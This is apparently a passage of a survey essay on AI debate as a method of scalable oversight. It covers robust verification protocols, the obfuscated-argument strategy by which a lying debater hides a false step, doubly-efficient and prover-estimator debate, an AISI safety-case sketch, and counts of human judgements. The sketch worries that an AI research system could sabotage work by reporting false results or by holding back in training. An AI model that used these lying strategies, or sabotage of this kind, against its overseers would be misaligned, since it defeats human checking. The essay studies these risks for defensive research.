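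Many procedures are less fragile. Chen and colleagues call a procedure ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. For these procedures, one of their protocols works roughly as follows:

1. The system lists every question it would ask a person, with the answers. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list, which prevents it from changing an entry later.
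2. Using an existing cryptographic method, it proves that the procedure gives the claimed result with the answers on that list.
3. The verifier picks entries at random and puts those questions to a person.

The mathematics that fails with an oracle is used only in the second step, when the person's answers are already recorded as data in a list, so nobody has to ask the person about a holiday with a warmth of 37.

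If the procedure tolerates up to 1% wrong answers, the result can be false only if more than 1% of the list is false. Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks, where ε is the tolerated error rate, so this case takes 200. The chance that 200 random checks miss every false entry is below 0.99^200, or about 13%, whether the list has ten thousand or ten million entries, and more checks reduce it further. The fingerprint is secure only against a system that lacks the computing power to forge it, but Chen and colleagues also give protocols that don't need this assumption and require more work from the verifier.

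They think robustness is natural when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that depends on a few of their answers is "not very meaningful". This is reasonable for an average of many ratings. The caffeine review may be robust if it combines fifty small trials, but not if one large trial dominates.

It does not hold for the legal contract that opens their paper, in which every passage has to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who introduced the example, mention multimillion-dollar losses from misplaced commas. If one passage in 10,000 is bad, 200 random checks would find it about 2% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that asking several people and taking the majority could make many tasks robust. Majority votes protect against random mistakes, but a dishonest system can choose where to lie. If five people judge each passage of the contract, the system can hide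 the bad one by misreporting three of the 50,000 answers. The verifier would then need about 33,000 random checks to have the same 87% chance of noticing, which is more work than reading every passage once.

Debate also needs stability when people's answers vary. The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues for stochastic oracles saves human effort only if small changes in the probabilities of those answers cannot add up to a large change in the conclusion. The version for consistent answers has no such condition, so a single small detail, such as a disputed comma, can decide the debate.

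Chen and colleagues' other setting drops robustness and assumes that the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. The verifier then needs to ask the oracle only one question, at a random point in a finite field. The original trick works again, but only because they assume that the oracle will answer at any such point. A traveller could not meet this condition, but a database could, because there is a standard way to extend its entries to a polynomial.

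These results are consistent with Irving's rule but narrow what follows from it. The protocols for robust procedures work with any oracle as long as the procedure tolerates errors. They therefore relativise, and meet his requirement with only one prover. The low-degree protocol applies to oracles that are unlike people, a case he had already set aside. The paper does refute the stronger claim that a human judge always requires two competing systems. The table above is still right about PSPACE as a whole, but a designer whose task is robust and takes polynomial time may not need the second debater. The rule also helped Chen and colleagues identify which part of the problem not to treat algebraically.

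It is unknown how many real tasks benefit. Chen and colleagues have not tested the protocols, and they list which realistic oversight tasks are robust as an open question. They also require a verifier who already has the procedure and lacks only the time to carry it out. They leave the case where people do not know how to do the task at all for future work.

### What Irving expects from theory

In the interview, Irving says he does not expect "proofs of safety of any kind". He hopes for theories with plausible assumptions, theorems that follow from them, and experiments on whether the assumptions hold, with judgement calls at every stage. He says one way to model fuzzy reasoning is as an exact computation that can call on heuristics nobody has spelled out, such as people's judgements about honesty or values. He doubts that any scheme can work for all heuristics, so theorists will have to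 find assumptions that are believable and strong enough to prove something. This is less ambitious than proving a theorem that holds for every oracle, and the conditions that Chen and colleagues impose are early attempts at such assumptions.

By June 2026 Irving had left AISI and co-founded Resolution, an alignment theory nonprofit. In an interview that month with Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described theory as a way to learn which families of algorithms fail and which might work, and he valued negative results because they can justify abandoning an approach. The relativisation rule is most convincing when used to rule out an approach. It gives a specific reason not to rely on the single-prover theorem when the judge is a person, but it helps much less in choosing that person.

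Some questions may resist formalisation even with unlimited computing power. The host of The Cognitive Revolution had asked a theorem-proving system to prove that "all is love", and it replied that this was a philosophical statement. Irving agreed that no amount of computation would make it formal. He also described a less extreme difficulty. The Alignment Research Center, a research group, publishes mathematical conjectures about AI safety and warns with each one that a proof or disproof may only show that it should have stated a different conjecture.

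## Obfuscated arguments and debaters with limited computing power

In the PSPACE theorem, Bob defeats a false claim because he always knows which half of it to challenge. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a way of lying that leaves him unable to tell which half to challenge. Alice gives an argument with many steps, and a few false ones are enough to make it fail. Both debaters know her conclusion is wrong, but neither can find a false step. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and at the time they had no fix.

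### A factor that nobody can find

Suppose Alice claims that 91 is prime. Bob can refute her without finding a factor. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime. The remainder doesn't reveal the factors, 7 and 13, but Bob can find those in a few seconds.

He cannot do this for RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company made by multiplying two secret primes. The Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable test of the same kind, quickly shows that the number is composite. But nobody has published its factors, and much of the world's encryption depends on such numbers being infeasible to factor.

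Alice now claims that RSA-2048 has no factors except 1 and itself. Every composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, so she has about 2^1024 candidates to rule out. She splits them into a lower and an upper half and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he could tell in every round, he could factor the number by following his answers for 1,024 rounds. So he has to guess, and a single wrong guess leaves him disputing a true claim. His chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 2^1024.

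Bob could tell the judge that one of the halves must be wrong, because his test shows that a factor exists. Alice can likewise reply that the proof behind his test contains a mistake she can't find. The judge then has two long arguments, each of which one debater defends and the other says has a flaw somewhere. If the judge checks individual steps, all of Bob's and almost all of Alice's will be correct.

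Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate. Bob might persuade the judge that finding a mistake in a proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048, so Alice's failure to find a mistake is stronger evidence than Bob's failure to factor the number. They use the example because it is simple, and they worry more about arguments that look like honest ones.

### A recipe for defending false claims

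They also give a general recipe. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, as far as either debater can tell, and makes two claims: "A is true" and "A implies F". One of these must be false. She then uses two more statements of the same kind, B and C, to divide each claim into two steps:

1. B implies A.
2. If step 1 is true, then A is true.
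3. C implies that A implies F.
4. If step 3 is true, then A implies F.

Exactly one of the four steps is false, and which one depends on facts that neither debater knows.

| A | B | C | False step |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Either | 1 |
| False | False | Either | 2 |
| True | Either | True | 3 |
| True | Either | False | 4 |

Each row has a probability of one in four. Alice can keep dividing the steps, and after ten levels she has 1,024, only one of which is false. Bob can honestly say only that any given step is 99.9% likely to be true.

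In ordinary language, Alice looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about as likely to be true as false if her answer is wrong. It must also sound like something an honest debater would argue. After several rounds, she is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support her answer easily. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this strategy worked for every physics question they had been using, including the one about the iceberg.

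Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments and already had about 30 claims in each. On the final claim where the debaters disagreed most, one gave a probability of roughly 100% and the other 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have to be at least 99% confident in a claim, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to ask.

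### Unlimited computing power

None of this contradicts the PSPACE theorem, because a debater with unlimited computing power can factor RSA-2048 and challenge the half that contains the flaw in every round. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that clever representations would let real debaters find the flaw too, but a system's way of understanding a problem may not help it find a flaw in an argument that approaches the problem differently.

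They conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers in the complexity class MA. Like NP, MA requires a proof of polynomial length, but the program checking the proof may use randomness and occasionally make mistakes. Under this limit, debate no longer lets a judge rely on arguments too large for anyone to write out, which it was supposed to do.

Theorists knew about the weakness before the human debates. Barnes and Christiano write that Irving and others had raised it several years earlier, and that their own contribution was finding that people can often construct such arguments in ordinary language. Barnes and colleagues describe an earlier example from the 2019 project, a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes, in which Barnes played both sides. She was confident it would if no energy was lost, because otherwise someone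 could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side had an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

Barnes and colleagues compare this debate with several formal examples. In one, two debaters know that a string of bits with some property exists, but neither knows the string. In another, they can count exactly over short ranges but only estimate over long ones. A liar who adds k to the true total can spread the excess evenly. Each time Bob picks a half at random, it contains about half of the remaining excess. If k is eight, the expected excess in his range is one after three halvings, and after ten there is probably none.

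The weakness was identified in theory, and the human debates suggested that it was common. The evidence that it is common is limited, because it consists of arguments that the team built and could not easily fault. A commenter who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Better physicists might have found some of the flaws.

### Writing the whole argument down

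Another commenter suggested that each debater write out a complete argument before the debate and let the opponent quote from it. Barnes answered that this works and is close to how she imagined running debates in practice. But the debaters need time to write everything down, so this approach can't handle problems outside MA.

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about what they call doubly-efficient debate, in which both the judge and the honest debater have limited time. Suppose that answering a question takes T steps, any of which may require a human judgement. The simplest version of their protocol is as follows:

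1. Alice writes out all T steps, with her prediction of what a person would say wherever a judgement is needed.
2. Bob reads the steps and points to one that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

The number of human judgements does not grow with T. The honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. For a task of a million steps, log T is about 20, so the honest debater does about 20 million steps, times some constant. Alice can no longer hide a false step, because she has written down every step and Bob can predict how a person would judge each one. To use her trick with RSA-2048, she would have to write out a division for each of the 2^1024 candidates.

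The theorem relies on cross-examination so that the judge doesn't have to read the whole record. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version without cross-examination, in which the debaters repeatedly halve the computation, as in the PSPACE proof. The judge's time then grows with the memory the computation uses.

A constant number of human judgements can still be large. When people's answers vary at random, the number depends on K, which measures how far the final result can move when those answers shift slightly. With the constants in the published protocol, K = 1 requires about 20 million judgements of a single step. These constants make the proof work, but nobody would choose them for a real debate.

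A stricter limitation is that people must be able to check the written record, at least in principle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the debaters to produce reasoning that people could judge correct through careful analysis, however long that took. They acknowledge that a very capable system might solve a problem quickly in a way that can't be written out at a manageable length for people to follow.

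### Who writes the record for a fuzzy question?

Alice writes the record, but she needs to know what a complete one would contain. The researcher's instructions determine this for the caffeine review, but nobody has such instructions for deciding whether to interview Eve. A recruiter who has read thousands of applications may be right nine times out of ten but unable to list her reasons in steps a newcomer could check.

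Barnes and Christiano expect this to be common. They think experts can justifiably be 90% confident about many more things than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. An expert may trust an idea because it has worked in many earlier cases, and debate has no good way to convey that experience. An AI system that has learned from millions of examples could be in the same position as the recruiter.

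The system could instead construct an argument that people can check, even if it reached its answer by another route. Honest debaters sometimes have to do this, so Barnes and Christiano don't regard it as a sign of lying. But the record then shows that the constructed argument holds up, and that argument may support the conclusion less strongly than the system's experience does.

A complete record may not settle a dispute about values. In the kidney case, one doctor can accept every step of another's argument except the one that puts years of life first. The argument has no hidden mistake for either of them to find, so it isn't obfuscated. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post objected more broadly that people with opposing worldviews will rarely agree that every step of a proof is valid, because each side has assumptions that let it dismiss the other's arguments.

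### Letting Bob be unsure

Writing everything down also gives up what made debate attractive, which was that the debaters could go straight to the point in dispute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to keep this advantage without requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to state how likely each one is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

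1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw uses his probability to produce a "yes" or "no", and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice divides the current claim into a fixed number of subclaims, and Bob gives each a probability.
3. More random draws turn those probabilities into "true" or "false" for each subclaim, and so for the claim as a whole.
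4. Alice can say that Bob's earlier probability for the claim was too high or too low. She gains if the new result bears her out and loses if it doesn't.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process on it.
6. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the random draws.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime, divides its possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob runs the Miller–Rabin test and gives her first claim a probability close to zero, so she will almost certainly miss the first reward. He doesn't know which range contains the factor, so he gives each of the ten claims about the ranges a 90% chance of being true.

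To recover, Alice has to show that one of Bob's estimates is wrong. For simplicity, suppose the judge could check a whole range. If Alice picks a range at random and says that Bob's 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the range doesn't contain the factor, and loses 0.9 the one time in ten that it does. On average she gains nothing, and the same is true if she says the estimate is too high. She could expect to gain only if she knew where the factor was.

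Bob states each probability as if he already knew the results for the earlier subclaims. Otherwise, ten separate estimates of 90% would imply a 35% chance that no range contains a factor. With this rule, he can say that if the first nine ranges contain no factor, the tenth certainly does.

Bob could give false probabilities that are consistent for several rounds, but he has to return to the truth by the time his estimates meet the judge's answer. The rewards grow from round to round, so an honest Alice can then profit enough to make up for her earlier losses.

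### What the 2025 theorem guarantees

The theorem has two parts, where n is the length of the question and ε is a small number that sets how much error the protocol tolerates. First, if Alice is honest, can answer all her own subclaims, and divides the question in a suitably stable way, she can expect a payoff of at least (1 − ε)/n on almost every question, whatever Bob does. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, some strategy for Bob limits her average payoff to roughly the share of questions she answers correctly, divided by n. Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice to do this, although the amount grows steeply with the number of subclaims per round.

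Together, these results mean that Alice's average payoff can be close to 1/n only if nearly all her answers are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers could therefore tell from her payoff whether training had succeeded. This check would be valuable where nobody has an answer key, but it works only if the trained Bob is as good as the one in the theorem. The proof constructs that Bob using a procedure that consults the right answers, so nobody could run it on a hard question. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists but leaves open whether training would find him. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theories of this kind should put learning at the centre.

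The guarantee also holds only on average over a stated distribution of questions, whereas the earlier theorems guaranteed a right result on every question. If training reaches equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly, which is over 96% if ε is 0.01. The judge may reward the wrong debater on some questions, as long as honesty is the better strategy over the whole set.

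The equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. Alice leads because the proof can construct Bob only when her strategy is fixed. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) lists the average-case guarantee and this weaker form of equilibrium as limitations, and offers a replacement protocol for the same class of stable problems.

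### Stable decompositions

Letting Bob be unsure creates a problem for an honest Alice. Suppose her conclusion requires eleven subclaims to be true, and all of them are. Bob gives each a probability of 91%. Each estimate is only nine percentage points too low, but multiplied together they give her conclusion a 35% chance of being true.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition called (ε, ρ)-stability. A decomposition is stable if changing the correct probability of each subclaim by less than ε always changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε, where ρ is a number below 1. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, changing each subclaim's probability by less than ten percentage points must change the conclusion's by less than five. In the argument with eleven necessary subclaims, the conclusion's probability changes by 65 points, so the argument fails. If the conclusion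 needed only a majority of the eleven, it would have a 99.98% chance of being true under Bob's estimates, and the argument would pass.

If an honest argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it, but a false argument becomes no easier to defend. Stability therefore affects the protocol's usefulness but not its safety. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural condition for fuzzy tasks, since an argument that a tiny change in one probability could overturn is unreliable anyway. They compare the condition to the way scientists test a review by leaving out one study at a time.

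But many ordinary decisions depend on several conditions at once, and a missing passport is enough to stop the trip to Bali. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest finding several independent pieces of evidence for each judgement and taking a majority vote. The traveller could check on her passport by email, on a tracking page and by telephone. If each source is wrong one time in ten and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than 3% of the time. If all three sources use the same database, they fail together, and the majority is wrong 10% of the time.

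The protocol cannot detect the shared database. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that no number of queries to the judge can establish that pieces of evidence are independent, so somebody has to know how the evidence was produced. This matters for safety because a majority vote over evidence that secretly comes from the same source can make a false conclusion look well supported. They suggest that people might judge whether the evidence is independent, perhaps after a further debate about it, but leave open how to do this in general.

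For Eve's application, somebody would have to find out whether her five referees formed their opinions separately. The judge's own opinions could also link the evidence, for example if a distrust of career breaks affects how she reads every reference. A contested value is a deeper problem because the formal definition requires each piece of evidence to agree, with high probability, with a fixed right answer. The doctors in the kidney case have no agreed answer for the evidence to match, so nobody can certify that the evidence is independent in the required sense.

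### Obfuscation in a safety case

In May 2025, about a month before the prover-estimator paper, UK AISI published a safety-case sketch examining what a developer would need to prove about an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works in an isolated data centre for perhaps twelve hours at a time, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and then returns something like a research paper. The developer has to argue that the system will not sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

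AISI lists the absence of winning obfuscated arguments as one of three main assumptions, along with good human input and evidence that the systems did not hold back during training. Its researchers connect debate to the truth through a hypothetical process, M, which expands every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each line of debate. M would require too much computation to run. The developer would argue first that debate gives roughly the same answers as M, and then that M's answers stay true for most tasks when its inputs change slightly.

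An obfuscated argument would make the first part fail, because M would eventually reach the false step and a debate would probably miss it. AISI therefore asks for a proof that the debate protocol approximates M. The 2025 theorem comes close to this for stable decompositions. The second part includes the claim that M is stable, but AISI leaves the evidence for that claim blank because its researchers were not sure how to support it. They also list as open empirical questions whether stability is a real problem and whether obfuscated arguments appear as predicted.

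Prover-estimator debate also brings back the problem from the iceberg debate, in which a debater changes the meaning of a term between subclaims. AISI notes that the protocol, unlike cross-examination, does not catch this, and hopes later protocols can combine the two.

AISI restricts the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes those that involve value judgements. That leaves out the kidney decision, and probably Eve's interview and the choice of a holiday too. Even for the remaining questions, AISI's researchers did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument for safety along these lines.

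### Missed by one theorem, repaired by others

Critics of the complexity analogy can point out that the theorems led people to hope for more than real debaters could achieve. The problem appeared in physics arguments with a few dozen claims, where the difference between PSPACE and NEXP has no practical meaning. Cross-examination had extended debate from PSPACE to NEXP, but it didn't help an honest debater who couldn't find the flaw in an opponent's argument.

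But the 2018 theorem stated its assumption openly, so Irving and others could question it before anyone ran the debates. Theory also helped separate this failure from other ways of losing. In a physics debate, the honest debater might lose because she is tired or has overlooked something obvious. The RSA-2048 example rules out those explanations, because Bob knows that Alice is wrong and no competent opponent would be expected to do better. Theorists could then change the rule that caused the problem, that Bob had to name the false step.

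Based on their proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving the debaters different roles, letting the critic express uncertainty, and rewarding the prover for finding inconsistencies in the critic's estimates. Designers can try all of this without knowing complexity theory, which supports the defenders' view that theory should guide design. However, the 2025 paper reports no experiments, so it can't show that the advice works with real systems and human judges.

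For fuzzy questions, the critics still have the stronger case. Doubly-efficient debate needs a complete record that people could check, and the voting method that makes prover-estimator arguments stable needs evidence that someone knows to be independent. The theorems state these requirements more precisely than the physics debates did, but they don't show an employer deciding whether to interview Eve how to meet either one.

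## From asymptotic bounds to a budget of human judgements

An employer may have one afternoon to decide whether to interview Eve, and she can't tell from a complexity class whether that is enough time. Two papers from 2026 come closer to an answer by counting what she has to do as the judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* counts the bits she has to read. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, counts how often she has to give a judgement. With a few assumptions about how long a judgement takes, we can convert both counts into hours.

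### Twenty-three bits

In the first paper, two debaters with unlimited computing power both know an n-bit input and write a transcript of any length. The judge is a program that reads one bit at a time from the input or the transcript, and which bit it reads next can depend on what it has already read. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem is the smallest number of bits that is always enough for the judge to decide correctly, provided the honest debater plays well.

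Suppose the question is whether a million-bit string contains an odd number of 1s. Alice works out the answer in about a million steps, each of which combines two bits into one, and writes down the result of every step. If a result is wrong, Bob gives its position, which takes 20 bits because 2^20 is just over a million. The judge reads those 20 bits, Alice's result for that step, and the two bits that went into it, for a total of 23 bits.

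In general, log₂(m) + 3 bits are enough if a circuit of m such steps solves the problem. Many problems in PSPACE probably need far too many steps for this to help directly, but each has an ordinary debate with a fast judge, so Alice can write out the judge's computation instead, which takes only polynomially many steps. The main theorem is that the problems a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits (at most a fixed multiple of log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is like PSPACE, except that the program also receives an extra string of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself.

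The judge cannot do much better. With ℓ yes-or-no readings, it can look at fewer than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, those positions must include every bit, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n, which is about 20 for a million bits. Letting the judge toss coins and err up to a third of the time saves at most three readings.

The paper concludes that an input of a million bits requires "only around 20 queries", however complex the problem. That figure is log₂ n, which leaves out the constant factor that O(log n) allows. If the fast judge's own program took n³ steps, the bound would be 63 bits, which is still tiny, so the complaint that asymptotic results hide large constants hardly applies here. The difference matters to theorists because proving that some problem in NP requires log₂ n + 6 bits would show that its circuits need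 at least 8n steps, and the best lower bound proved for an explicit problem is about 5n.

### What a person would read

Twenty-three bits would store fewer than three letters of ordinary text, so the count can't measure reading time. Twenty of the bits are an address, like a page and line number. The other three are enough because the judge already knows the whole circuit, including what the disputed step is supposed to do and where its inputs came from.

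A person reading prose doesn't have this knowledge. Suppose Bob directs her to the line "so we exclude this trial" in the caffeine review. She needs to know which trial it was, what was wrong with it, and which flaws justify exclusion under the instructions. The closest equivalent of the formal check is therefore one step together with everything she needs to understand it. If that came to 170 words, about the length of a round in the physics debates, she could read it in a minute and might then think about it for ten. The theorem supports the claim that she has to check only one step, but it doesn't cover how long she has to think about that step.

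It also relies on Bob finding the faulty step among a million, which he can always do if his computing power is unlimited. With limited computing power, he could not identify the faulty step in an obfuscated argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists several open questions: whether the logarithmic count still holds when debaters have limited computing power, how it changes when some steps require human value judgements, and whether debates between real language models show a similar pattern.

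### Ninety-nine papers

Li and colleagues drop the assumption that Bob can find the fault. In their example, Alice, an AI system, has carried out a social science project and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone has agreed to accept the claim if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. There are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them meet this standard.

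If Alice's claim is false, at most 49 papers meet the standard, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of finding a misreported paper by checking one of the 66 at random. If Alice had said that only 50 papers supported her, a single false entry could have overturned the majority, and his chance could have been as low as one in fifty.

| Papers that Alice says support her | Fewest false entries if there is no majority | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of picking a false entry |
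|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

The third column is the fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, we give each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of sub-claims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all the sub-claims that meets this condition. When Alice claims 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob then picks one sub-claim, with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, correcting all of Alice's false sub-claims would change it, so they have a total weight of at least 1, and Bob's chance of picking one of them is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

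The weights matter when some evidence counts for more than the rest. Suppose the rule also requires one large trial to support the claim. Reversing the trial alone would change the conclusion, so it gets a weight of 1, and the total weight rises to 4.9. Bob now picks the large trial about 20% of the time and each of the 66 papers about 1.2% of the time. If he chose evenly, he would pick the trial only once in 67 attempts on average. Auditors do something similar when they check large invoices more often than small ones.

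Before the debate, the designers set a limit on sensitivity, written ρ. If Alice's argument exceeds it, Bob can show this by calculation, and she loses immediately. The limit is the same condition as the stability Brown-Cohen and colleagues require in prover-estimator debate. The robust procedures of Chen and colleagues are a special case, since a procedure that tolerates 1% of its answers being false has a sensitivity of at most about 100.

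An honest Alice can also lose because of the limit. If exactly 55 papers support her, she is right about the majority, but her argument has a sensitivity of 9.2. With a limit of 4, she would lose unless she found a different argument. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural for fuzzy judgements, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues considered the stability restriction to be.

### From sensitivity to working days

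One round rarely reaches a claim that a person can judge quickly, so the claim about the paper Bob picks becomes the new one in dispute. Alice divides it into sub-claims, and Bob picks again. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining sub-claim, called a leaf, and Alice loses if the person's answer differs from hers. If her opening claim is false, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so the number of debates needed to expose her grows in proportion to ρ^d. This bound holds for each individual question and every strategy Alice might use.

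Li and colleagues do not convert this into hours, but an example shows how to start. Suppose there are three rounds, Alice makes 99 sub-claims in each, and a person needs ten minutes to judge a leaf. With ρ = 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim. The chance that 191 debates all miss it is at most (63/64)^191, or just under 5%.

| How people check the claim | Human judgements | Time at ten minutes each |
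|---|---|---|
| Judge every leaf | 970,299 | 90 working years |
| Debate with ρ = 50, for 95% confidence | About 374,000 | 35 working years |
| Debate with ρ = 4, for 95% confidence | 191 | 4 working days |

(A working year here is 1,800 hours, and a working day is eight.) The difference between the last two rows comes entirely from refusing to hear fragile arguments. More rounds also take more of the judge's time. With five rounds instead of three and ρ still at 4, the judge would need about 3,070 debates, or 64 working days.

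The paper also proves that no protocol could do much better without further assumptions about how people judge. Even a checker that can see the entire argument must ask for human judgement on at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d leaves to reach the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε. For ρ = 4, three rounds and 95% reliability, the minimum is 58 judgements, so no protocol could cut the 191 by more than about 70%.

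To see why, suppose the person's answers make the claim true. Because the argument is sensitive, changing some small set of those answers would make the claim false, and for at least one such set, the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about any of its leaves. If it asks about none of them, it gives the same verdict whether the claim is true or false. The proof assumes that every leaf holds a different question and that every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ. It also treats human judgement as a black box. A protocol could do better by using how the judgement works, as single-prover proofs do with a program, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of a human judge.

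The 58 judgements include any that Bob asks for while preparing his case. If he can predict people's answers accurately, he could instead go through all the leaves himself, as in doubly-efficient debate, and point to one that Alice got wrong. People might then need to make only one judgement. Li and colleagues mention this alternative but call the computation infeasible in most cases. This example needs fewer than a million predictions, which a computer might well manage. With ten rounds there would be about 9 × 10^19 leaves, and Bob would have to go back to sampling. So the method whose computation grows faster could still be the better choice for a question of moderate size, just as an exponential algorithm can beat a polynomial one on short inputs.

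### A judge who slips once in twenty

So far we have assumed that the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that people misjudge 5% of leaves at random, as a tired but unbiased reader might.

The effect depends on how we combine the 191 debates. Li and colleagues write that Alice will be "caught" if the debates are repeated enough times, but they don't state a voting rule. Their theorem fits a rule that rejects Alice's claim if she loses even one debate, because in their model an honest Alice never loses. A majority vote would not work, since a false claim may survive 63 debates out of 64.

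If the judge errs in 5% of debates, an honest debater will almost certainly lose under the one-loss rule. Alice's probability of getting through all 191 debates without a mistaken verdict is 0.95^191, or about one in 18,000, and she is more likely than not to have lost after 14. For her to have a 95% chance of surviving all 191, people could misjudge at most about one leaf in 3,700.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse this conflict in a setting with one AI system and no opponent. A person asks the system for details that she can check, rejects its claim if any check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed. Each additional check makes her less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. In one of their examples, an accurate check would pass a false claim one time in five. The reviewer carries out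 her first check correctly 98.5% of the time, and fatigue lowers this by 0.1 percentage points with each further check. She wants to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. Reviews of between two and eleven checks meet both targets, but a twelfth check makes her too likely to reject a true claim. For the 191 debates and a 5% error rate, no length of review would keep both false acceptances and false rejections to 5%.

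The designers could instead allow Alice some losses and judge her by the total. Over 191 debates, an honest Alice would lose about 9.6 on average and a dishonest one might lose as few as 12.2 on average, a difference too small to tell them apart reliably. A test that is right 95% of the time, whether Alice is honest or dishonest, would take about 2,900 debates, or roughly 60 working days.

The majority votes that Chen and colleagues recommend work better. If seven people judge every leaf independently, an honest Alice survives all 191 debates about 96% of the time, but this takes 1,337 judgements. Allowing appeals would take fewer. One person judges each leaf, and if the verdict goes against Alice, five others judge the same leaf and the majority decides. With 201 debates, this rule exposes a false claim 95% of the time and clears an honest Alice almost 99% of the time. For an honest Alice,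 it takes about 250 judgements on average, or a little over five working days. Random slips therefore add about a third to the original budget if the designers plan for them.

Zhang and colleagues also consider what happens when the total effort is fixed, so that more checks mean less attention for each. They compare two ways for a reviewer to check a claimed product of two matrices (tables of numbers). She can multiply the matrices in full, or she can run five quick randomised tests, each of which misses a wrong product at most half the time. Under their assumptions, her chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2% if she does the full multiplication and at most 3.3% if she splits the same effort among the five tests. Only the five tests are therefore guaranteed to meet a 5% target, though the full multiplication would meet it too if it were half as demanding as they assume. They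 made up these difficulty figures for illustration and tested no human reviewers, so whether splitting a task helps real people still has to be measured. They also cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgements of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable, which suggests that 5% may be optimistic.

### When the budget is worth calculating

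These results partly answer the objection that complexity theory is uninformative about a question of fixed size. The debate query count is a logarithm plus a small constant, and the bounds of Li and colleagues are exact inequalities that hold for any ρ and d. A designer can therefore enter her own numbers and learn whether she needs four days or thirty-five years, without inventing a family of ever larger questions.

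Kovařík and Carey obtained a bound of this kind in 2019. In one of their models, each argument reveals one binary digit of some fact about the world, and each fact can matter at most half as much as the one before it. If the possible answers span a range L, the debate's error after N rounds is at most L/2^k, where k is √N rounded down. This bound is a sixteenth of the range after 16 rounds and about a thousandth after 100. As with the 99 papers, the judge can stop early because no single missing detail can change the answer much.

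For small questions, the calculation may show that debate is unnecessary. Suppose the employer will interview Eve if most of her five referees recommend her, and Alice reports that four do. If fewer than three actually recommend her, at least two of those four reports are false, so the sensitivity is 2. The employer would need five random checks for 95% confidence, and could telephone all five referees in the same time. Debate saves time only when an argument has far more parts than anyone could read.

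To obtain the numbers, somebody must also choose a rule for combining the sub-claims, and everyone must accept it before the debate starts. "Believe it if most correct papers support it" is a plausible rule for a statistical assumption. No such rule exists for weighing a career break against a glowing reference, and two reasonable rules could give Eve different results. The theorem can give the number of checks each rule would require, which may help a designer reject one that is too fragile to supervise, but it can't determine which rule is fair to Eve.

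### What makes a sub-claim true

The model used by Li and colleagues, like the earlier oracle models, defines the correct answer to a leaf as whatever the judge says. A judge in this model therefore cannot err on 5% of leaves. The calculations above work only because they add a separate right answer, which the judge sometimes fails to give.

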